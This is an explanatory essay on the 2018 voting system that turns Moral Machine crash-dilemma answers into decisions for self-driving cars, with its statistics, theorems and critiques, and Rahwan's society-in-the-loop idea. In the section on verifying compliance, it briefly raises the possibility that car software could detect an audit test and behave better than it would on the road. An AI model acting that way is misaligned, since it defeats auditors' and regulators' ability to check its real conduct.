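# Neil Gaikwad, the Moral Machine and the use of voting to settle ethical decisions by machines

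## The 2018 proposal and the Moral Machine answers behind it

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems should make moral choices. Some researchers try to write ethical principles into software, while others collect judgments from many people and compute a decision from those. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) takes the second approach. Its voting system picks an outcome for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which will kill somebody whatever it does. The system draws on answers from 1.3 million people who judged accidents of this kind on the Moral Machine, a website of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

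Nobody has a formal specification of correct ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries, and the team wanted to get around this obstacle. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, writing about fairness in machine learning in 2012, had conceded that without such principles one must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". But if ethicists cannot agree, it is hard to see how society could. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that agreement is unnecessary because an algorithm can aggregate conflicting opinions.

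They took their tools from computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In 2017 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had already suggested modelling the moral values of many people and having the models vote on what to do, partly because one person's odd moral mistakes might cancel out when many views are combined. Rachel Freedman and colleagues were meanwhile doing something similar for kidney exchange. They asked 289 paid online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, and used the resulting weights to break ties between equally good sets of transplants. This scheme involves no voting, and Noothigattu and colleagues object to the way the weights are interpreted. They argue that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much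 to society.

Seven people wrote the 2018 paper. Ritesh Noothigattu, Pradeep Ravikumar and Ariel Procaccia worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Neil Gaikwad, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan worked at the MIT Media Lab. Gaikwad is listed second, but the paper does not list individual contributions, so readers cannot tell from it which part was his. Gaikwad, now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, writes on his page that he built the system "along with his colleagues".

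The procedure has four steps:

1. Data collection: people look at pairs of possible outcomes and pick the one they prefer in each pair.
2. Learning: from each person's picks, an algorithm fits a model of that person's preferences over all possible outcomes.
3. Summarization: the algorithm combines the individual models into a single model that approximates everybody's preferences together.
4. Aggregation: when a dilemma arises, the system derives from the single model how people would rank the outcomes at hand, and applies a voting rule, which is a procedure for turning many rankings into one collective choice.

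An alternative is one possible outcome of a dilemma, and a pairwise comparison is a person's choice between two alternatives. A voter is a person whose comparisons go into the system. The voters answered questions about invented accidents beforehand, and the system uses models of their preferences instead of asking them to vote on the actual accident. The team meant the vote as a last resort, for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

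### What visitors saw, and how it became 23 features

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its design in detail. Its main part, the Judge mode, presented dilemmas in sessions of 13. In each dilemma, the car could either stay on course or swerve. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared the other. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. They could leave mid-session or play as many sessions as they liked.

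The characters came in 20 types: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman, large man, large woman, male and female athlete, male and female executive, male and female doctor, homeless person, criminal, dog and cat. Either both groups were pedestrians, or one group was in the car and would die if it hit a concrete barrier. Pedestrians crossed on a green light, on a red light, or at a crossing without signals.

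Each Moral Machine session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species, and the number of characters. The thirteenth was completely random. For a gender dilemma, the program drew between one and five female characters and put their exact male counterparts on the other side, such as a male doctor for a female doctor, so that the characters differed only in gender. It then varied three more things independently of the contrast: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These choices allow about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

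For the voting system, Noothigattu and colleagues described each alternative by 23 features of the group that dies. One feature records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. Another records legality, with three possible values: crossing legally, crossing illegally, or no legal question. Twenty more each count the characters of one type, and the last is the total number of characters, which is the sum of those twenty counts.

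In one alternative of a dilemma reproduced in the paper, the car kills its passengers: a woman, a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl. The list for this alternative has "passengers" for the relation to the car, "no legality" for the crossing, a 1 for each of those five types, a 0 for the other fifteen, and a total of 5. In the other alternative, the car kills a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat. A visitor who chose to spare the pedestrians contributed one pairwise comparison, which ranked the first list over the second.

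The list omits one feature, whether the car has to swerve. The website varied this in every dilemma, and Awad and colleagues measured its effect, but two alternatives that differ only in this respect have identical descriptions in the voting system.

### One dataset, two purposes

The voting system used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. Each voter gave 14 answers on average, which is slightly more than one session's worth and fewer than the number of features. Noothigattu and colleagues were the first to publish work using the dataset.

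The voting paper depended on the Moral Machine answers, not on the conclusions that Awad and colleagues drew from them. It appeared in April 2018 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. *Nature* published the Moral Machine study that October. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan are co-authors on both papers. According to the contributions statement in *Nature*, Awad and Dsouza built the website and collected the data. Gaikwad is not an author of the *Nature* study.

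The website's original purpose was to find out how people make ethical judgments about self-driving cars. Noothigattu and colleagues say their work began when they noticed that the answers could also be used to automate such judgments. The choice of dilemmas depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of gender has good reason to generate thousands of dilemmas in which the victims differ only in gender, whereas a designer who wants a car to act well would probably start from the accidents that cars get into.

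Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people, more than twice the number of comparisons in the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues do not comment on the gap. The most likely explanation is that they used an earlier snapshot of a dataset that was still growing, since they first circulated their paper in September 2017, about thirteen months before the *Nature* article came out. The larger total also includes unfinished sessions and repeat sessions by the same visitor. Awad and colleagues give a sample size of 35.2 million for their main results.

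### What the visitors chose

Awad and colleagues summarized the answers with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For an attribute such as age, it is the probability that visitors spare younger characters minus the probability that they spare older ones, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. The effect for age was 0.49. Since every age dilemma set younger characters against older ones, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The smallest of the nine effects was 0.06, for letting the car stay on course over making it swerve, which is roughly a 53 to 47 split.

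Sparing humans over pets was the strongest preference, followed by sparing more characters over fewer, and then sparing the young. Next came sparing people who cross legally, people of higher social status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, with staying on course last. The study also compared single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The criminal ranked between the cat and the dog.

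The sizes of these effects, including the 0.49, reflect both the visitors' preferences and how the program paired the groups. It almost never set men against men or pets against pets. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, and would increase those of legality, being a passenger and swerving.

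Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in an optional survey, no personal characteristic reversed the direction of a preference. Men and women, rich and poor, religious and unreligious visitors all leaned the same way, by different amounts. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how similar their nine effects were, which produced three clusters:

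- A Western cluster holds North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster holds Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster holds Latin America, France, and territories with a history of French rule.

The preferences for the young and for high-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from Southern countries also strongly favoured women and fit characters, and had a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for lawful crossing were about equally strong everywhere. Some differences were correlated with social conditions. For instance, visitors from countries with more economic inequality tended to favour high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries).

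### The answers as a basis for decisions

Awad and colleagues cautioned that policymakers should not take their data as the final word on what societies prefer, and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. The same answers must meet a higher standard when a system uses them to make decisions than when they are used only to describe opinion.

Visitors to the site selected themselves. About 70 percent of those who gave their details were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered for the United States by reweighting the American respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only one country and assumes,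 for example, that the older women who visited the site think like those who did not. Noothigattu and colleagues gave each voter equal weight, so a country's influence on the result depends on how many of its people took part. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

The first limitation the team lists is the quality of the answers, since visitors may have known little about the issue or clicked through quickly. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of this noise cancels out when the system combines over a million models. That is plausible for careless errors, which go in all directions, but combining models does not correct errors that most visitors share or bias in who took part.

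The Judge mode also leaves out uncertainty. Every character is exactly what it appears to be, and every victim dies. Visitors could include injuries and unknown outcomes in dilemmas they designed themselves, but those dilemmas are not in the data. A real car would have to work with the probability that the shape ahead is a child and the probability that braking late will kill rather than injure. The comparisons do not show how voters would weigh such risks against each other, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their alternatives are too coarse in this respect.

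They also openly question the features, asking whether gender and profession should affect who lives. In 2017 a German government commission had already issued rules for automated driving, the ninth of which prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. Engineers could delete such features before the learning step, but then the engineers or the commission would decide which moral considerations count, and voters would only weigh the rest.

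The hardest problem is that the website made people choose, with no option for visitors who thought a car should treat men and women alike. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, how self-driving cars should act. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

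The group without the extra option gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, a useful result because the method was simpler and the sample better. On gender, 87.7 percent of this group chose to save women, while 97.9 percent of those given the extra option wanted equal treatment. Bigman and Gray worried that people liked this option only because it did not mention killing, so in a second study of 843 Americans they reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but on lawfulness 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obey the law. In a third study of 993 Americans, 89.9 percent would rather allow on the road a car that considers only things like the number of victims than one that also considers age, gender and status.

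Bigman and Gray imagine that the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the method of asking can change the answer. But they argue that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided on some other ground, because every dilemma varied at least two things. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. They also object to the wording, because "treat equally" sounds more pleasant than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy. The rewording in the second study had lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

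Their best evidence is unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each attribute ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The answers of 585,531 users are compared below with the results of the other two methods.

| Attribute, strongest effect first | Side that visitors spared more often | Most common slider answer | Survey answers when equal treatment was an option |
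|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Favour humans | Not asked |
| Number | More characters | Favour more | Favour more |
| Age | The young | Favour the young | About 80% equal |
| Law | Those crossing legally | Favour the lawful | Equal in study 1; 53.1% favour the lawful in study 2 |
| Social status | Higher status | Equal | 84.7% equal (study 2) |
| Fitness | The fit | Equal | 88.8% equal (study 2) |
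| Gender | Women | Equal | 97.9% equal (study 1), 92.6% (study 2) |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians | Equal | Equal |
| Intervention | Staying on course | Equal | Equal |

Awad and colleagues think the slider answers confirm their study, because preferences that were strong in the dilemmas stayed strong and weak ones gave way to equal treatment. They concede one discrepancy, on social status, where visitors favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but then said that status should not count. They suspect this reflects an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, which may have kept some answers near that point, though more than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider.

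The two teams disagree mainly about age, and neither dataset settles the question. There is little left to dispute about gender, fitness and status, because most people in both datasets want the car to disregard them when asked directly. The voting system learned only from the forced choices, so it has weights for male and female characters, athletes and executives, and it applies them whenever a dilemma involves such people.

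Researchers still use the forced-choice averages as a standard of human opinion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each language model on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas and scores it by the distance between its nine effects and those of the human visitors. By that measure, a model whose choices don't depend on gender is further from human preferences than one whose choices favour women exactly as much as the visitors' did.

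## How individual answers become a decision

The voting system must use about 14 answers from each voter to choose between outcomes that most voters never saw. Noothigattu and colleagues give every voter a weight vector, a list of 23 numbers that measure how much each feature of an outcome matters to that person. Since the features describe the victims, most of the weights should be negative. A voter who is especially keen to save girls should have a strongly negative weight for girls.

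### From answers to weights

The team used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, based on work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and the statistician Frederick Mosteller in 1951. In this model, a person comparing two outcomes gives each a utility, a number for how good it is, and picks the outcome with the higher number. The utilities vary randomly, so the same person might choose differently on another day.

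In the voting system, the mean utility of an outcome is a weighted sum: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Suppose that a voter's weight is −1.0 for a girl, −0.6 for an elderly man and zero for everything else. An outcome that kills one girl and two elderly men then has a mean utility of −2.2. The utility on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that mean, with a variance of ½. The difference between two independent draws of this kind has a variance of 1, so the probability that a voter with weight vector β prefers outcome x to outcome z is

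P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Here x − z is the difference between the two feature lists, β·(x − z) is its weighted sum, and Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. If the two outcomes have the same mean utility, the probability that x is preferred is 50 percent. It rises to 78.8 percent if x's mean utility is higher by 0.8, and to 97.7 percent if it is higher by 2.

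An algorithm then looks for the weight vector that makes the voter's actual answers most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. The search is easy for this model because the logarithm of the likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so it has no lesser peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. This made fitting 1.3 million vectors feasible.

Although convenient, a weighted sum cannot represent every moral view. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, found an example in the Moral Machine data. If an adult woman is added to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman, the addition cancels out in x − z, so a weighted sum has to treat the two dilemmas alike. Visitors did treat such pairs alike when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when that side was crossing on red, they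 were harsher on a child with an adult than on a child alone. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law but not the adults with them, and a preregistered experiment with new participants mostly confirmed the pattern.

Leaving out such effects reduces accuracy only slightly overall. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a single weighted sum to 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians, pooling all visitors, and it correctly predicted 75.6 percent of the choices they had held back for testing. A neural network, which can combine the features in any way, got 76.8 percent. Disagreement between people limits accuracy more. Always predicting the more popular answer to each exact dilemma would have been right only 80.4 percent of the time, and no model that makes the same prediction for everybody can do better on these data. A separate model for each voter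 could in principle, which is a good reason for the voting system to start from individuals.

### Averaging the voters

Once every voter has a model, Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weight vectors to get the weight vector of a single summary model. This does most of the computation before a dilemma arises. The more obvious method is to work out how each model would rank the outcomes and hold a vote on the pooled rankings, but a car with failed brakes has only a split second, which is too little time to run 1.3 million models.

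The team justifies the averaging with a short proof. Among all Thurstone-Mosteller models of this form, the one with the average weights produces utilities closest to the average of the voters' utilities. They judge closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They would have preferred a model that reproduces the average of the voters' *rankings*, but they found no straightforward way to compute one, so they used utilities as a proxy.

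The proxy can give a different answer. Suppose outcome A has one more unit of some feature than outcome B but is otherwise identical, and three voters give that feature the weights below.

| Voter | Weight on the feature | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 78.8% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 78.8% |
| 3 | −2.0 | 2.3% |
| Average | −0.133 | 53.3% |

The average weight is negative, so the system picks B. Yet two of the three voters lean towards A, and the average of their probabilities of choosing A is 53.3 percent. The summary model puts the probability of preferring A at only 44.7 percent (Φ(−0.133)).

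The third voter wins because this model gives more weight to voters who answer consistently. If a voter faced this same choice between A and B 14 times, picking A 11 times would give a weight of 0.79, and picking it 13 times would give 1.47, nearly twice as much influence on the average. A consistent minority can therefore outweigh a majority that wavers, unlike in an ordinary election, where each ballot counts once however sure the voter is.

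One could defend this on the grounds that people sometimes answer more consistently when they care more. But they also answer consistently when they apply a simple rule without much thought, and we can't tell the two apart from the clicks alone.

### Why the voting rule makes no difference

The last step is supposed to be the vote. Social choice theorists have studied many voting rules, and these can pick different winners from the same rankings. Plurality picks the outcome with the most first places. The Borda count, with five outcomes, gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on down to 0. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that they did not have to choose between such rules. Their Theorem 4.1 covers every rule with these properties:

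- Anonymity: only the share of voters with each ranking matters, not who those voters are.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all outcomes alike, so if two outcomes trade places in everybody's ranking, they trade places in the result.
- Monotonicity: if a winning outcome moves up in some rankings, it still wins, and no losing outcome becomes a winner.

Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar voting rules have all three properties. According to the theorem, if the rankings come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, the outcome with the highest mean utility is among the winners under every rule with these properties.

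The proof uses a relation the team calls swap-dominance. Outcome a swap-dominates outcome b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For instance, the order a, c, b must be at least as common as b, c, a. In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, an outcome always swap-dominates those with a lower mean utility. The noise has the same distribution for all outcomes, so the higher of any two utility values is more likely to belong to the outcome with the higher mean.

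Suppose that a swap-dominates b, but a rule chose b and not a. If we swap a and b in the surplus rankings that have a above b, b only moves up and a only moves down, so by monotonicity a still loses. But the new set of rankings is the old one with a and b swapped, so by neutrality a must win. This is a contradiction, so whenever b wins, a wins too. A rule has to choose at least one outcome, and the outcome with the highest mean utility swap-dominates all the others, so it is always a winner.

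The theorem allows ties, so even a useless rule that declared every outcome a winner would satisfy it. The team proved a stronger result for the Borda count and for Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an outcome beats head to head. Under either rule, only outcomes with the highest mean utility win.

The choice of voting rule therefore does not affect this system's decisions. When a dilemma arises, the computer multiplies the features of each outcome by the average weights, adds them up and picks the outcome with the highest total. It does not construct any rankings or count any votes.

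This does make the system's choices more consistent. Suppose that half the voters rank five outcomes in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x. If u and v turn out to be impossible, it picks y, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. This cannot happen with the summary model, because each outcome has a fixed score that does not depend on which other outcomes are available.

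Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theory to weaker kinds of dominance, such as a majority preferring one outcome to another. With unrestricted rankings, seven well-known rules can choose one outcome over another that a majority prefers. They proved that when the rankings come from a suitable probability model, many rules avoid this, and those rules all select the same outcome. They welcome the result because designers can then cite the good properties of all those rules to justify a decision.

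That seems too generous to the system, because the rules agree only after averaging has removed the cases on which they differ. Among real voters, a majority may prefer a to b, another majority b to c, and a third c to a. A summary model cannot reproduce this cycle because it gives each outcome a single mean utility. The good properties hold relative to the summary model's rankings, not the voters' own. In the example with three voters, plurality and the Borda count both pick A when applied to the average of the individual models, but B when applied to the summary model. A designer who wanted to defend choosing B would therefore have to defend the averaging that produces the summary model.

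Noothigattu and colleagues mention the compromise of summarizing the voters as a mixture of several models instead of one. They expect this to be more accurate, but their theorem would not cover it, so the choice of voting rule could matter again.

### What the tests measured

The team first tested the method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. The main simulation had 20 voters, 10 features and five outcomes per dilemma. To test the learning step, they generated noisy comparisons from the true weights, fitted a model to each voter's comparisons, and checked how often the fitted models produced the same winner as the true weights. To test the averaging step alone, they gave the system the true weights and checked how often the summary model picked the Borda winner of the individual models. They then varied the settings one at a time.

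| Simulation | Learning, 30 comparisons per voter | Learning, 100 comparisons per voter | Averaging, with many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% | Not applicable |
| 3 outcomes instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

The last row is the closest to the Moral Machine, which had 23 features, but its 74.6 percent came from simulated voters who answered more than twice as many questions as the real ones did. The simulations also favoured the method because the simulated voters followed the Thurstone-Mosteller model exactly and their weights were scattered symmetrically around a common centre. The average represents the typical voter fairly well in a population like that, but less well where people fall into opposed camps of different sizes.

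On the Moral Machine data, Noothigattu and colleagues tested only the averaging step. They picked voters at random, drew a ranking from each voter's fitted model, and applied the Borda count to these rankings. Then they compared the winner with the summary model's choice. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives, falling gradually to 95.1 percent with ten.

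These two figures measure how often a fast calculation agrees with a slow one, not how often the system predicts human choices correctly. Both calculations use the same fitted models, so if the models misrepresented the voters, both could be wrong and still agree just as often. The figures do show that reversals like the one with three voters were rare in this test, occurring in under 2 percent of the dilemmas with two alternatives.

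The team says it could not repeat the learning test on real data because nobody knows which outcome 1.3 million people would choose together if their true preferences were available. It could have run a more modest test by fitting the models to some of each voter's answers and predicting the rest, but it does not report doing so.

### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

Each voter made only 14 comparisons, so the learning step needed testing more than the averaging did. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for truly accurate models. Their formula also implies a more basic problem, which they don't discuss.

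If a voter's 14 comparisons are linearly independent, meaning that none of the 14 difference lists x − z is a combination of the others, the 23 weights can always be set so that the voter's chosen outcome leads by exactly 1 in every comparison. With these weights, the probability of all 14 answers together is about 9 percent. Doubling the weights increases every lead to 2 and the probability to 72 percent. Doubling them again raises the probability to 99.96 percent. Scaling the weights up further always improves the fit, so no weight vector maximizes the likelihood.

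The direction of the vector is just as uncertain as its length. Nine independent changes to the weights would leave all 14 leads the same. One of them never changes any decision, because the total number of characters is the sum of the other 20 counts, so adding an amount to all 20 character weights and subtracting the same amount from the weight on the total has no effect. The other eight can change decisions in dilemmas the voter did not see.

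This is true whatever the voter answered. A visitor who answered by flipping a coin 14 times would also get a perfect fit, so the model could not be used to distinguish careless voters from principled ones. Some sessions will not have met the independence condition, but the likelihood still has no maximum whenever at least one weight vector correctly predicts all of a voter's answers.

The usual fix is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The team does not mention one in the paper. The software must have stopped at some point, since the team obtained 1.3 million vectors and averaged them. But without a penalty, the length of many vectors would depend on when it stopped, and so would those voters' influence on the average. The errors may still largely cancel out over so many voters. Checking this would require comparing the summary model's choices with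 answers that were not used in the fitting.

One remedy is to ask people more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues point to a later project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and the fitted models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy.

The other remedy is to let voters' answers inform each other's models. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, did this with Moral Machine data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their model treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution for the person's group, such as a country, and estimates the group and its members together. If a voter's own answers give little information about a feature, the estimate stays near the group's average. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together. Someone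 who puts a high value on babies, for example, probably puts a high value on pregnant women as well. Kim and colleagues also replaced the separate character types with 18 broader features such as "female", "old" and "doctor", which leaves fewer weights to estimate.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on people who had finished a full session of 13 dilemmas, fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128. A version that treated voters as unrelated to each other, as the voting system does, did not improve, because one person's answers had no effect on another's weights. The researchers plot the first model's gain but do not state it in percentage points. The comparison probably makes the voting system look better than it is, since even the version with unrelated voters assumed a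 normal distribution for the weights, which stops them from growing without limit.

Pooling assumes that people cluster around a group norm and that few hold extreme views. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubts that societies look like this and suspects that Kim and colleagues chose the normal distribution mainly for convenience. Sivill rebuilt their model with data from a virtual-reality driving study of 201 people, and it predicted 82 percent of the choices. In simulations of Moral Machine participants, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, found that neural networks did better than the group model when its assumptions did not match the simulated population. In a voting system, a wrong assumption would matter most for people with unusual views and few answers, because pooling would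 pull their models towards everyone else's views before the averaging began.

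## Whether the result puts society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), one of the system's designers, argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* that to control algorithms with broad effects, society as a whole should set their values and check that they comply. He posted an early version of the article in August 2016, two months after the Moral Machine went online. The longer version is dated July 2017, two months before the team first circulated the voting paper.

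### From an operator to a social contract

Engineers often keep a human in the loop of an automated system, an operator who supervises the machine, handles exceptions and corrects mistakes, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan gives the operator two functions. One is to catch errors, such as a credit-scoring program rejecting an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age. The other is to be accountable, because an operator who will bear the consequences of a failure has a reason to prevent it.

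Putting an expert in charge of a machine works as long as everybody wants the same thing from it. Everyone on a plane wants it to land safely, so the pilot doesn't have to decide whose interests count. But passengers and pedestrians may want different things from software that controls millions of cars, and an expert in charge of it would have to choose between them. Rahwan says that society must therefore agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

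Political philosophers call an agreement of this kind a social contract. In Thomas Hobbes's 1651 version, people accept a powerful government because it enforces agreements between strangers. Later thinkers wanted the government to carry out the will of the people and answer for violations of their rights. Rahwan thinks widely used algorithms now govern parts of people's lives in a similar way. He summarizes his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop.

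He names three gaps between this ideal and current practice:

1. Articulating values: ethicists and lawyers are good at spotting violated rights, but they can't always state their expectations in a form that engineers can program.
2. Negotiating trade-offs: a car that puts its passengers first may shift risk onto pedestrians, who had no part in the decision. Somebody has to measure such costs, and then people have to agree on an acceptable balance.
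3. Verifying compliance: engineers can't always describe what their systems do in terms that ethicists and lawyers can check. Meanwhile, both the technology and people's values keep changing.

Rahwan also lists efforts to close these gaps. He lists the Moral Machine under the first gap and computational social choice as a potential solution to the second. The voting system, from a paper he co-wrote, combines the two.

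### The system measured against the three gaps

The system does best at articulating values. Noothigattu and colleagues turned 18 million clicks into 23 numbers that a car's computer can apply in a split second. But weights can express only some moral views. A right is a limit that other considerations cannot outweigh, whereas in a weighted sum, enough of one consideration can outweigh any other. Suppose the weight is −1.0 for a person and −0.15 for a dog. The car would kill six dogs (−0.90) to spare one person, but it would kill the person to spare seven dogs (−1.05). Other weights would move this threshold, but as long as dogs count for anything, some number of dogs will outweigh a person. Groups on the Moral Machine had at most five characters, so the answers don't show whether voters would accept such a threshold at any number of dogs.

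The system computes trade-offs that nobody negotiated. In a negotiation, people learn what others would lose under a policy, make concessions and can refuse the deal. The visitors answered alone, and the team averaged their models. People normally know when they are entering into a contract, but the visitors were answering a survey about their moral judgments and did not agree to be bound by the result.

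The system also cannot represent the trade-off between passengers and other road users in the form regulators are likely to face. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) give an example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each reduce the total to 20 deaths, but Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Differences like this come from small choices repeated over millions of miles, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist when it drives between the cyclist and a truck. The voting system cannot describe either program because each alternative records its victims as all passengers or all pedestrians. Awad and colleagues accept that answers about all-or-nothing crashes do not solve this statistical problem, but consider them a useful starting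 point for studying it.

To verify compliance, Rahwan wants auditors to examine an algorithm's behaviour rather than its source code. They could run a car's software in simulated traffic and see whether it exposes pedestrians to more risk than passengers. But the software might detect the test, perhaps from the unusually high number of moral dilemmas, and behave better than it would on the road, so he also wants it monitored in real traffic.

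The voting system would be unusually easy to audit, since anyone who had the 23 average weights could work out its choice in any dilemma. But Noothigattu and colleagues do not print the weights in their paper, so readers cannot find out how much more weight the system gives a doctor than a homeless person. They also don't propose a way to monitor the cars, a date for asking people again, or a way for people to object. Running the procedure again on new answers would be technically simple, but no institution has the duty to do it.

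On the project's MIT page, Noothigattu and colleagues claim that the system would probably decide as if they had asked all 1.3 million voters and combined the opinions in a way that "satisfies mathematical notions of social justice". Their tests do not show this, because they never compared the system's choices with voters' own opinions on new dilemmas. The mathematical notions also only require a voting rule to treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and a rule could do both even if every voter wanted cars to hit the homeless.

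Time scale also matters, because Rahwan likens society's role to public feedback on regulations and laws rather than on frequent small decisions. The system partly fits this description, since the team fixes the average weights in advance and they apply to every crash, like a law. But each voter judged about 14 single accidents, and nobody showed the voters the general policy that their answers produced, which they might well have rejected. When Bigman and Gray asked people directly about policy, large majorities opposed considering gender, fitness or status.

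Awad and colleagues sketch a slower loop, in which monitoring bodies collect data on how the cars perform, surveys such as the Moral Machine measure public opinion, and a regulator uses both to set the rules for carmakers. They expect the process to take many rounds and perhaps to be "painfully slow". The regulator may overrule the visitors' answers, whereas the voting system builds them into the car's decisions without anyone reviewing them first.

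### Whether public opinion should decide

The best defence of the voting system is that its designers claim little authority for it. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only as a last resort, and they want to add ethical and legal principles over time, beginning with simpler settings where these are easier to specify. The principles would not have to cover every case, because the car could fall back on the vote. The car has to do something even when the law doesn't cover the situation, and the alternative to the public's view may then be the view of whoever wrote the software.

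Rahwan draws on the 20th-century American journalist Walter Lippmann to discuss the limits of public engagement. Lippmann held that public opinion does not reason, investigate or bargain, and that nobody can be well informed about every policy. He wanted the public to act as a check on power, relying on experts who disagree in terms that ordinary people can follow. Rahwan sees much merit in this, but he thinks Lippmann overlooked that the public also shapes moral values, which experts cannot dictate even if they can tell people that exercise is good for them.

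Rahwan concludes that public values must influence the standards by which we judge experts and algorithms, but this is not enough to justify the voting system. Someone could accept his conclusion and still not want the victim of a crash to be chosen based on the public's answers.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that people can refuse to use a machine if they disapprove of its ethics. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, an unpopular rule for rare crashes could lead to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. Regulators therefore also have a good practical reason to find out what the public thinks, whether or not the public is right.

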